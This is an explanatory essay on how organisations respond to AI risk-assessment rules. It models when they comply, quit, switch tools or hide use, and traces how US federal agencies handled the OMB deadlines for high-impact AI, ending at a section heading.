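# When oversight burdens lead organisations to drop AI, replace it or use it undisclosed

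## What counts as an assessment requirement, and how can an organisation respond to one?

An assessment requirement is a rule that makes the use or sale of a technology depend on testing, documenting or reviewing its risks. Medicines are a familiar example. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for similar rules on advanced AI, recounts that the next year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Governments put comparable conditions on aircraft and medical devices, and in the last few years have begun to put them on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan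 or urgent medical care.

An organisation subject to an assessment requirement may do the assessment and act on what it learns. It may also treat the assessment as a formality, stop using the technology, switch to something the requirement does not cover, argue that the requirement never applied, or keep using the technology without disclosing it. Two requirements with the same wording can therefore affect safety quite differently, depending on how organisations respond.

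### Kinds of requirement

Under approval before use, a product cannot be sold until a regulator agrees. Carpenter (2009), in *Approval Regulation*, describes this as control of market entry through a submission process, in which the regulator holds a partial or full veto and judges the product on an experimental record. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs this way. The strength of the veto can vary a lot. The 1938 drug law gave the agency only 60 days to refuse a drug and no power to check whether it worked. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

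Self-assessment leaves the judgement with the organisation. A White House memorandum from April 2025, listed in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires this of federal agencies that use "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Before deploying such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on the public, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. An internal reviewer who did not help develop the AI adds comments, and a named official signs to accept the risk. No outside body has to agree, though agencies had a year to document their safeguards or stop using the AI.

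In an outside audit, someone independent does the testing. New York City's law on hiring software, the subject of *Null Compliance* (2024), requires employers to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias and publish the result, whatever it is. A disclosure rule requires less, typically a notice to the people affected and some record-keeping. Colorado moved towards this approach in 2026, when it dropped yearly impact assessments for AI in consequential decisions but kept duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

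An outright ban is the most restrictive kind of rule, but it is not strictly an assessment requirement, because no test result would make the banned use legal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Union has added a ban on using AI to generate sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent. A duty to disclose isn't an assessment requirement either if the organisation can meet it without examining any risks. Bans and disclosure duties are still worth comparing with assessment requirements, because organisations can respond to any of the three by dropping AI, replacing it or using it undisclosed.

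### One hospital and its triage tool

At a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses an AI tool to rank waiting patients by urgency, based on their age, symptoms and vital signs. A new rule requires the hospital to test the tool on its own patients, record who could be harmed, get an independent review, fix any problems and publish a summary. If it does not, it must stop using the tool.

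Real rules come close to this. Federal agencies must presume that AI for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act, puts software that prioritises emergency-department patients in the "high-risk" category even when it makes no diagnosis.

**Substantive compliance** means doing the assessment and changing the system or its use where the findings justify it. Suppose the test shows that the tool ranks older patients too low when they have a heart attack without chest pain. The hospital has the supplier correct the model, and until then a nurse checks every patient over 70. If the test had found no problem, leaving the tool unchanged would also have been substantive compliance.

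**Symbolic compliance** produces the same documents with little or no effect on the tool. The hospital copies the supplier's brochure into the form, a committee meets once, someone signs, and the waiting room runs as before. This need not be cynical. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies, many of whom feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking because they lacked the time and staff to do better. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on civil rights law in American companies, identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries between the statute and the firm. A duty to ensure "appropriate oversight" of a triage tool would meet all three if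 a consultant interpreted it and nobody checked it against what happens to patients.

This pattern existed in hospitals well before AI. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* describes health organisations that create committees, task forces and job descriptions to show a regulator that they have responded, without changing how they treat patients.

**Abstention** is stopping a use, or never starting it, because of the requirement. If the hospital switches the tool off, it still needs a way to sort patients. This **fallback** might be a nurse with a paper protocol, an older scoring system, or order of arrival. Whether abstention makes patients safer depends on how the fallback compares with the tool, and a rule that covers only the tool leaves out that comparison. The federal memorandum partly addresses this problem by requiring impact assessments to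 consider the effects of not using the AI as well as of using it. It also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

**Displacement** means moving the activity to another tool, provider, user or place that the requirement does not cover. The hospital might hire a telephone service in another jurisdiction to do the sorting. Displacement can overlap with abstention. If the rule covers only systems that learn from data, and the hospital goes back to software that applies a fixed formula, it has both abstained from using the AI and displaced the activity.

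**Reclassification** changes the official risk category of a use while the use itself stays the same, and the change may be correct or mistaken. The European Commission places tools that estimate healing times for managing hospital beds, and tools that book appointments, outside the high-risk category for emergency services. If a hospital uses its software only to forecast bed needs but had mistakenly filed it under triage, moving it is a correction. If nurses use the forecast to decide whom to see first, the new label is wrong. The right category depends largely on how people use the output, which the label alone doesn't show. Federal agencies that decide a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact must put their reasoning in writing and publish a summary.

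**Concealment**, or quiet continued use, means continuing a covered use without the required assessment or disclosure. For example, the hospital keeps using the tool to rank patients and publishes nothing. The term applies whether its managers decided to keep quiet or have never heard of the rule. It does not apply to lawfully exempt uses, such as the small, short pilots that the federal memorandum exempts if the chief AI officer has certified them.

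The hospital could also leave the tool as it is and join an association that lobbies to delay, narrow or repeal the requirement. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that Colorado's original AI law drew immediate criticism for its breadth, its likely burden on business and the uncertainty over how to comply. The governor signed its replacement in May 2026, less than two months before the original law was to take effect. The EU has postponed its requirements for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Such changes benefit organisations that waited to comply. But Deng and colleagues find that companies often begin writing policies and hiring staff when they expect regulation, so a rule can change behaviour before it applies, and perhaps even if it never does.

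An organisation can press for changes to a rule while supporting its aim. Organisation scholars have long used Oliver's 1991 scale of responses to outside demands, which runs from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation, meaning attempts to change the demand itself. *Using institutional theory to analyse hospital responses to external demands*, a study of hospitals in five European countries, found manipulation among the better-run hospitals, whose leaders worked to shape outside demands to improve quality. Hospitals without stable leadership, competent managers and coherent outside demands were more likely to conform out of habit, defy the demands or conform only on paper.

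An organisation can also combine responses. da Silva and Rossoni (2024), in *How Professional and Market Logics and the Conflict between Institutional Demands*, studied four Brazilian hospitals going through voluntary accreditation and needed a middle category, "customisation", for those that met part of the standard and adapted the rest to suit themselves. The invented hospital could easily test its triage tool properly, skimp on the independent review and forget about a second tool in the children's ward.

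### Whose response it is

The hospital's management switches off the triage tool and reports, truthfully as far as it knows, that the hospital no longer uses AI to sort patients. On a busy night, a nurse types symptoms into a chatbot on a private phone and asks which patient sounds worst. This is **shadow AI**, the use of AI tools at work that the employer has not approved or does not know about. Even if everyone answered truthfully, a survey of managers would find that the hospital had abstained from using AI for triage, while a survey of nurses would find that it was still in use.

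Suppliers and their customers can also respond differently. If the supplier withdraws the tool because it decides the assessment costs more than the market is worth, the supplier has abstained. Its customers may switch to a competitor's tool that has passed an assessment, presumably the rule's intended result, or to a general-purpose model that nobody has tested for triage. A count of withdrawn products doesn't show which alternative customers chose.

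Rules also differ in whom they bind, and the party they bind may lack the information an assessment needs. Most New York employers who use hiring software lease it from a vendor, yet the audit duty falls on the employer, and neither the employer nor the auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data. Deng and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which a model's developers often cannot see the user data held by the companies building on it. An honest assessment of the triage tool needs both the supplier's knowledge of how the model works and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patients.

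### Why the responses look alike from outside

Imagine a researcher who searches the invented hospital's website for the summary that the rule requires.

| Response | Is AI still sorting patients? | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive compliance | Yes, with changes where needed | A summary |
| Symbolic compliance | Yes, as before | A summary |
| Abstention | No | Nothing |
| Displacement | Possibly, somewhere else | Nothing |
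| Reclassification | Yes, as before | Nothing, or a note that the rule does not apply |
| Concealment | Yes, as before | Nothing |

A hospital whose summary is missing may have no AI, an exempt use or a hidden use. *Null Compliance* gives this situation its name. In New York, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an investigator who finds no audit report cannot call that a violation. The employer may have no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have concluded that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have completed the audit and chosen not to publish it. It may even have complied, by emailing a notice or posting the report on a page that the investigator could not find. Researchers can therefore measure a rate of compliance, but they cannot subtract it from 100% to get a rate of non-compliance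 or evasion.

Finding a summary is also not enough to separate substantive from symbolic compliance. The researcher would have to know what the tool did before and after the assessment.

### What the burden consists of

Most of the hospital's alternatives to compliance make sense mainly because assessment takes money and staff time. The money goes to auditors, test data and specialists to judge the results. Staff time can be harder to find than money. Across the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the teams responsible for this work were short of people, and companies tended to keep their engineers on building the product. Start-ups struggled more than large firms with dedicated teams, and a small rural hospital would probably have the same difficulty.

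Delay is also a burden, because the hospital pays for a tool it can't yet use and patients go without whatever benefit it has. In companies, staff who push for reviews that would hold up a launch often meet resistance from their leaders. Legal uncertainty adds to the burden. New York's definition depends partly on how much weight an employer gives the software's score, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. In May 2026 the European Commission published its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but only in draft (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). A hospital that had started early would have been working without them, towards a deadline that then moved by 16 months.

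The remaining burden is the risk of a bad finding. Once the hospital has written down that its tool ranks some older patients too low, a regulator or a bereaved family's lawyer may be able to use that document. Employers in New York face a similar risk. A published audit that shows a large gap between groups could help someone bring a discrimination claim under federal law, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish. *Null Compliance* argues that this gives employers a strong incentive towards what researchers call deliberate ignorance. An auditor charges about the same for a good tool as for a bad one, but the expected cost of a bad finding rises with the danger of the tool, so this burden is greatest for the hospitals whose patients would gain most from a test.

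## When does it pay to comply, quit, switch or hide?

Five quantities are enough for a simple model of how an organisation responds to a requirement to have its use of AI assessed. V is the value of the use to the organisation, and C is the cost of the assessment. If the organisation carries on without an assessment, the regulator finds out with probability p and imposes a penalty F. A substitute that the requirement does not cover delivers a fraction s of V.

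| Choice | Payoff | Response it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | V − C | Substantive compliance |
| Quit | 0 | Abstention with no useful fallback |
| Switch | sV | Displacement, or abstention with a useful fallback |
| Hide | V − pF | Concealment |

These payoffs include harm to patients or job applicants only if the organisation itself pays for it, so they can help predict what an organisation will do but do not show which responses are better for society.

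Complying and hiding both preserve the full value V, so the choice between them depends only on C and the expected penalty, pF. The organisation complies if C is less than pF and hides if C is more. Let k be the smaller of the two, which is the cost of keeping the use. With no substitute, the organisation keeps the use if V is greater than k and quits otherwise. With a substitute, it keeps the use only if V − k is greater than sV, which means that V must exceed k/(1 − s), and switches otherwise. It never quits in this case in the model, because a substitute with any positive value is better than none.

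Under the requirement, an organisation is more likely to keep a valuable use of AI than a marginal one, but it is no more likely to assess the valuable use honestly.

### One hundred uses

Take 100 uses of AI whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in thousands of dollars, and a penalty of 200.

| Case | C | p | s | Comply | Hide | Quit | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 40 | 0.1 | none | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
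| (b) | 40 | 0.3 | none | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| (c) | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 33 | 0 | 0 | about 67 |
| (d) | 15 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

In case (a) the expected penalty is 0.1 × 200 = 20, half the cost of an assessment, so nobody complies. The 80 uses worth more than 20 continue in secret, and the other 20 uses stop.

Case (b) triples the chance of detection, which raises the expected penalty to 60. Assessment costs 40, so it is now cheaper than hiding, and organisations comply for the 60 uses worth more than 40. They drop the 20 uses worth between 20 and 40, which they previously hid, so tougher enforcement increases both compliance and abstention.

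Case (c) adds a substitute that delivers 40% of each use's value. A use worth 50 would leave the organisation 10 after an assessment, but switching gives it 20. The threshold for complying rises to 40/0.6, or about 67. The substitute replaces all 40 uses that had stopped and about 27 of the 60 that had complied. Still no use is concealed, but assessments cover only a third of the original uses.

In case (d) the assessment costs 15 and the probability of detection falls back to 0.1. The expected penalty of 20 now makes complying cheaper than hiding, and the threshold drops to 15/0.6 = 25. Three-quarters of the uses are compliant, more than twice as many as in case (c), even though detection is only a third as likely.

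Enforcement makes organisations that keep an AI tool assess it rather than hide it, but it doesn't stop those with a good substitute from switching. Making assessment less burdensome can encourage compliance and discourage switching. A better substitute leads both compliers and hiders to switch, starting with the least valuable uses of the tool.

Partial measures can also have no effect. In case (a), cutting the cost of assessment from 40 to 25 would not change any decisions, because hiding would still cost only 20. In case (b), raising the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.9 would not change any either, because everyone who keeps the tool already complies. Real organisations differ in their costs and chances of detection, so the overall response would be more gradual. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) simulates a more gradual response, in a setting where an AI company must remove people's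 data from a trained model and an auditor checks how thoroughly it has done so. In the simulation, higher fines bring less and less extra compliance beyond a certain level.

### Deterrence and the cost of staying hidden

The formula for the payoff from hiding, V − pF, comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. He meant this to include tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery. An offender gains Y but, with probability p, receives a punishment that takes away f. For someone who is neutral about risk, and so cares only about the average result, the offence is worth Y − pf, where Y corresponds to V and f to F.

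Only the product of p and F matters in that formula, so a fine of 600 with a 10% chance of detection deters exactly as much as a fine of 200 with a 30% chance. Becker concluded that a government dealing with risk-neutral offenders could save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously, because inspectors cost money whereas a fine mostly transfers it. However, offenders who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, and offenders who like it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker reported that judges' experience and American data on seven felonies both suggested that offenders belong to the second group. Hospital boards are presumably more cautious than those offenders, so the finding may not apply to them.

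*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Indian data protection and adds a reputational loss to the fine. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is the legal maximum of 2.5 billion, and the reputational loss is 1 billion. Complying pays once the joint probability of a breach and a penalty for it exceeds about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. This follows from the figures used, but the example assumes that a company expects the maximum fine, and the compliance cost and reputational loss are invented.

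Becker's argument for huge fines is weaker if offenders can pay to avoid being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one, because it encourages spending on avoidance. Suppose that in case (a) an organisation can spend 15 to cut its chance of detection by two-thirds. With a fine of 200, this isn't worth doing, because it lowers the expected fine by only about 13. If the government triples the fine to 600, the same 15 lowers the expected fine by 40. Hiding now costs 35 in total, which is still less than the 40 for an honest assessment. The tripled fine therefore produces no compliers, instead of the 60 it would have produced without avoidance, and 65 uses stay hidden at greater expense. The fine would have to exceed 750 before anyone complied, compared with 400 without avoidance.

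Tripling detection instead of the fine would fail in the same way, unless better inspection also made avoidance less effective. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, recommends designing investigations and rules of evidence so that concealment is hard to sustain, for instance by exploiting how difficult it is for several people to keep their stories consistent. He regards the money spent on cover-ups as pure waste, and argues that punishing the cover-up itself has a mixed effect, because whoever still covers up then has more reason to hide that too. A later model, described in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, partly supports Becker. In it, a government raises the fine and cuts back monitoring at the same time. Avoidance brings less benefit when there is little monitoring to avoid, and if that effect is strong enough, the maximum fine may be best after all.

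Avoidance also makes enforcement statistics hard to interpret. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found conditions under which a harsher policy leads to fewer arrests but more offences. A regulator that imposes fewer penalties after toughening its rules therefore can't assume that compliance has improved.

### Why fixed costs weigh most on small organisations

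Much of the work in an assessment is the same whether a tool serves 2,000 patients or 40,000. Someone has to read the rule, assemble test data, run the test and write it up. Suppose the same triage tool is worth 300 to a large hospital and 30 to a small one, and the assessment costs each of them 40. That cost is about 13% of the tool's value to the large hospital and more than its full value to the small one. With a 0.3 chance of detection and a fine of 200, the large hospital complies and the small one quits.

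In the model, small size alone does not favour hiding over complying, because V cancels out of that comparison. Small organisations have more reason to hide if they also expect lighter fines or fewer inspections. If the fine depended on turnover and came to only 50 for the small hospital, its expected penalty would be 15, and it would keep using the tool without disclosing it.

The fixed cost depends on what an organisation already has. In 2021, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included a quality management system in his cost estimate. Such a system is a set of documented procedures and costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. European Commission staff had left it out because, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they thought counting it would be misleading when most companies making AI already had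 one. Both sides could be right about different companies, since an established maker of medical devices might pay almost nothing extra, while a start-up would pay the whole amount.

The burden of regulation rises with firm size before it falls. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* measured the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance tasks, and found that it was about 47% higher in firms with around 500 employees than in the smallest firms. The share then declined, and The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* puts the gap between medium-sized and large firms at 18%. That decline fits the fixed-cost argument, but fixed costs alone would make the share highest in the smallest firms. The researchers' possible explanations for the low share in those firms include rules that treat small firms more lightly and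 uneven enforcement.

The choice model also suggests that the wage measure can understate a rule's burden, because a small firm that drops or hides a product spends nothing on compliance. The measure also omits outside lawyers and consultants. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. That seems too little to reverse the pattern, though firms with no compliance staff may well rely on outsiders more.

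### Reputation, uncertainty and fear of the answer

If exposure would also damage an organisation's reputation and cost it 250 in lost business, on top of the fine of 200, the expected cost of hiding in case (a) rises from 20 to 45. This is more than the assessment costs, so 60 comply and 40 quit, as in case (b). The effect depends on customers finding out and caring. A hospital's patients might do both, but a firm that screens job applications has employers as customers, and it is the applicants who have most reason to object.

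An organisation that sees only an even chance that the rule covers its software will halve the expected penalty. In case (b) this cuts the penalty from 60 to 30, below the cost of assessment, and 70 uses continue unassessed without anyone necessarily intending to break the law. If the uncertainty is about how to comply, an organisation can pay for an assessment and still fall short. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that only 15 of the 45 planned technical standards for AI had appeared by October 2025, when the main duties were still due the following August. The alliance represents small technology firms and was arguing for the delay that they later got, but it is still hard for a firm to budget for a test that hasn't been specified.

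Organisations don't know the true value of p either. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a mathematical model of a firm and its inspector, the firm cannot tell whether the inspector has the capacity to do the job. Each period without an audit is some evidence that the inspector doesn't, even if the inspector is trying hard. A new AI regulator that starts slowly may therefore lead firms to expect little enforcement. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) reach a result more favourable to regulators by assuming that some offenders keep a fixed impression of the risk unless the authority reveals how much it enforces. If enough of them overestimate the risk of being caught, the authority does best to enforce lightly and keep quiet about it. Individuals may behave like that, but companies with lawyers who follow every enforcement action probably don't, at least not for long.

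The model also assumes that a single decision-maker knows about every use. In the earlier example, the hospital's managers compared V with C and quit using the triage tool, but a nurse then consulted a chatbot on a private phone. The nurse, who could not carry out a formal assessment anyway, weighed an easier shift against a small chance of a reprimand. Some of the 40 uses counted as stopped in case (b) may likewise continue as shadow AI. A larger fine on the hospital would change the nurse's behaviour only if managers looked for undisclosed use. They have a reason not to look, because once they find it they can no longer say that they were unaware of it.

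That is one form of a wider fear of what an assessment may find. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this fear among AI suppliers and their customers. A supplier chooses how easy its system is to audit, and the customer chooses how closely to monitor it. Greater care in either choice makes it more likely that a regulator will have evidence to act on if the system does harm.

Suppose that each assessment in case (d) carries a 10% chance of a finding that would cost the organisation 100 in lawsuits or repairs. The expected cost of complying rises from 15 to 25, while hiding still costs 20. All 75 compliers stop complying, leaving about 67 uses hidden and 33 switched. An organisation that thinks further ahead might also count the accidents that a test would prevent, which favours complying. But patients bear much of the harm from those accidents, while the hospital bears nearly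 all the cost of the finding.

### What a purely financial model misses

Becker thought that more than money mattered, and his formula for the number of offences includes a catch-all term for other influences, such as how law-abiding people are. In the choice model, being law-abiding would add to the cost of hiding. If a hospital's doctors would find it shameful to run an untested tool in secret, and the hospital would pay more than 20 to avoid that shame, case (a) becomes case (b) without extra inspectors.

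Lauren Edelman's research on American civil rights law shows that such norms can be powerful. Her *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which led formal protections to spread. Dobbin and Sutton's *Strength of a Weak State* (1998) found that employers set up special offices to handle the new employment laws and kept doing so after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. A model based on pF has trouble explaining this. By then middle managers had come to describe the offices as a sensible way to keep workers loyal and productive, so V, or at least managers' account of it, had changed as well as the expected penalty.

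Those offices may not have done much for employees. Edelman's work is best known for its account of symbolic compliance, which the four payoffs leave out. Suppose that in case (b) an organisation can produce convincing paperwork for 5, with a 5% chance that the regulator investigates further and imposes the fine of 200. The expected cost is 15, compared with 40 for a real assessment and 60 for hiding. Now 85 uses continue with paperwork, 15 stop, and nobody does a real assessment. A researcher who counted published summaries would see compliance rise from 60 to 85.

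The result depends on how rarely anyone looks beyond the paperwork, and court decisions provide evidence on this. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges often treated an employer's grievance procedure or anti-discrimination policy as a sign that it had not discriminated, without asking whether the policy worked. Each policy accepted without examination was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything. For a policy that the judge had examined and found adequate, the fall was about 70%, so employers did nearly as well with an unexamined policy as with an adequate one. By the end of the period, judges were accepting at least one policy unexamined in about a third of opinions. Some judges may have decided for the employer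 first and cited the policy afterwards, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

These findings undermine the assumption, shared by all the cases, that the government decides what counts as an assessment and the organisation then responds. Edelman argued in *Working law* that managers help to decide what broad, ambiguous laws mean in practice. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe how employers came to treat internal policies as symbols of compliance before judges adopted the same view. If the same happens with AI assessments, whatever most companies already file could become the standard for a good assessment.

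Some paperwork under civil rights law has also produced results. Krieger and colleagues cite research on agreements in which federal contractors accepted goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and were held accountable for the results. Those agreements increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and diversity evaluations, which had no such targets, had little effect on those numbers.

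## What did US federal agencies do when told to assess high-impact AI or switch it off?

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and mark the ones that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. From December 2024 they had to put safeguards around those uses or stop them. By comparing inventories, outsiders can see when an agency completes an assessment, changes a label, retires a tool or lists one late, which is more than they can usually see of a private firm's choices.

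No regulator fines federal agencies, so the penalty they face differs from the one in the choice model. The only sanction in the rules is the order to stop using a tool, and the agency itself decides whether the tool meets the requirements. The current rules give the public no rights. An agency that ignores the rules mainly risks trouble with the White House, Congress and the press.

### Two memoranda and two deadlines

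The requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB first set it out in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, which gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Agencies had to write an impact assessment, test the AI in realistic conditions, monitor it, train its operators and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead.

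An agency that could not do all this in time could request a non-renewable extension of up to a year for a particular use. Its chief AI officer could also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact". The new memorandum kept most of the practices, including testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeals. It dropped the duties to notify people and to offer an opt-out, and reduced community consultation to a channel for feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, after which they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not. Under the old rules, a use with a full extension would have had until December 2025, so the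 replacement in effect gave it four more months.

M-25-21 kept the waivers and added an exemption for small, short pilots. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to these pilots "where practicable" and, where possible, let the people involved opt out. The earlier memorandum had exempted only controlled tests and evaluations of products an agency might buy.

### The first deadline: mostly extensions

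By mid-December 2024, agencies had listed 1,757 AI uses and marked 227 of them as affecting rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, accounted for 145 of the 227. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported that 206 of the 227 had received extensions, so about nine in ten of the uses the first deadline was meant to cover did not have to meet it. Independent evaluation was among the practices agencies most often wanted more time for.

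Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, gave a more positive account in *AI in Action*. She reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, and she mentioned extensions only "in select cases". Both sets of figures can be right, because a use missing even one practice needed an extension. Fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had a way for people to appeal or opt out, so this was probably one of the missing practices. Agencies had evidently done a lot of work by the deadline, but completion rates don't show how good the assessments were or whether any tool changed because of them.

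More agencies then reported, and by 23 January 2025 the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* contained 2,133 uses, 351 of which affected rights or safety. The summary figures do not show whether the additional 124 had extensions, met the deadline, or missed it and kept running without an extension. If none had an extension, the share with one falls from 91% to 59%.

An extension lets an agency lawfully postpone the choice between complying and not using the tool. It at least puts the tool on a list with a deadline, though the 2025 memorandum then replaced that deadline.

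### The 2025 inventory

The next inventory held 3,611 uses. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The total was 69% higher than the previous inventory's fuller January count. GovExec reported that it had more than doubled because it used the earlier count from December 2024. Part of that 69% increase came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokesperson attributed to the agency starting to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

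*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That is a poor result, but it doesn't mean that 85% of uses violated the requirements, because agencies had prepared their inventories for a deadline in late January 2026 and the safeguards were not due until April. A use also counted towards the 85% if a single field was blank, whether the agency had skipped the work or only failed to record it.

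Brookings also tried to follow individual tools from one year to the next, and could match just over 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained the high-impact label for the first time. The 32 downgrades included nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Brookings read the 85% retention rate as a sign of some consistency between administrations.

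That rate covers only tools whose names stayed the same. The 2024 inventory had 351 marked uses, and the 175 and the 32 account for 207 of them, so about 144 have no match. Agencies may have renamed, merged, retired or omitted these. The untraced group is more than four times the size of the downgraded one. It could include some of the worst responses and also some of the best, because an agency that substantially reworks a tool after an assessment has a good reason to rename it.

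### April 2026, agency by agency

Around the April deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table groups the answers and inventory changes reported in its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* by the type of response each most closely matches.

| Agency | What it reported or changed | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Substantive or symbolic compliance; abstention for the four |
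| Labor | Reported full safeguards for its one high-impact use, and that it had paused or stopped anything below standard | Substantive or symbolic compliance; abstention |
| NASA | Reported removing uses that fell short; still lacked an independent review for its one high-impact use | Abstention; partial compliance |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses | Abstention; partial compliance |
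| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Reclassification |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use | Reclassification; continued use past the deadline |
| General Services Administration | Reported stopping nothing; published an inventory without risk levels | Unclear |
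| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Listed no high-impact uses | Unclear |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply | Unclear; missed the public deadline |

Veterans Affairs is the agency most likely to have complied in substance on a large scale. Its tools include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it stopped or set back only about 4% of the high-impact uses it had deployed. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, had complained that the department's 2025 entries contained less about protecting veterans than the previous year's. The April update formally filled the gaps, but a department complying only symbolically would also have completed the fields, so the update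 does not show whether the tools became safer.

The Department of Energy's two downgrades look like a plausible correction. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had labelled Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 high-impact, but both are general-purpose assistants, and helping someone draft an email does not decide anyone's rights. The same assistant could also summarise a file that an official then acts on. The inventory lists the software rather than each use of it, so it does not show whether this happens. The department did not reply to FedScoop's questions.

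The department also had one of the few waivers that FedScoop could find. It had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so had no requirement to waive. Waivers may be scarce because agencies found the practices manageable, but it is also easier to relabel a use as not high-impact. To grant a waiver, the chief AI officer must make a written finding based on a risk assessment of that system, report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the waiver may remove only one practice. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact removes every practice and requires only a written explanation and a public summary.

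An inventory with no high-impact uses is similarly hard to interpret. The Small Business Administration reported none in April, and in September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The April report is therefore weak evidence that the agency had no high-impact uses, though the inspector general's conclusion doesn't prove that it had any.

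### Homeland Security's update in July

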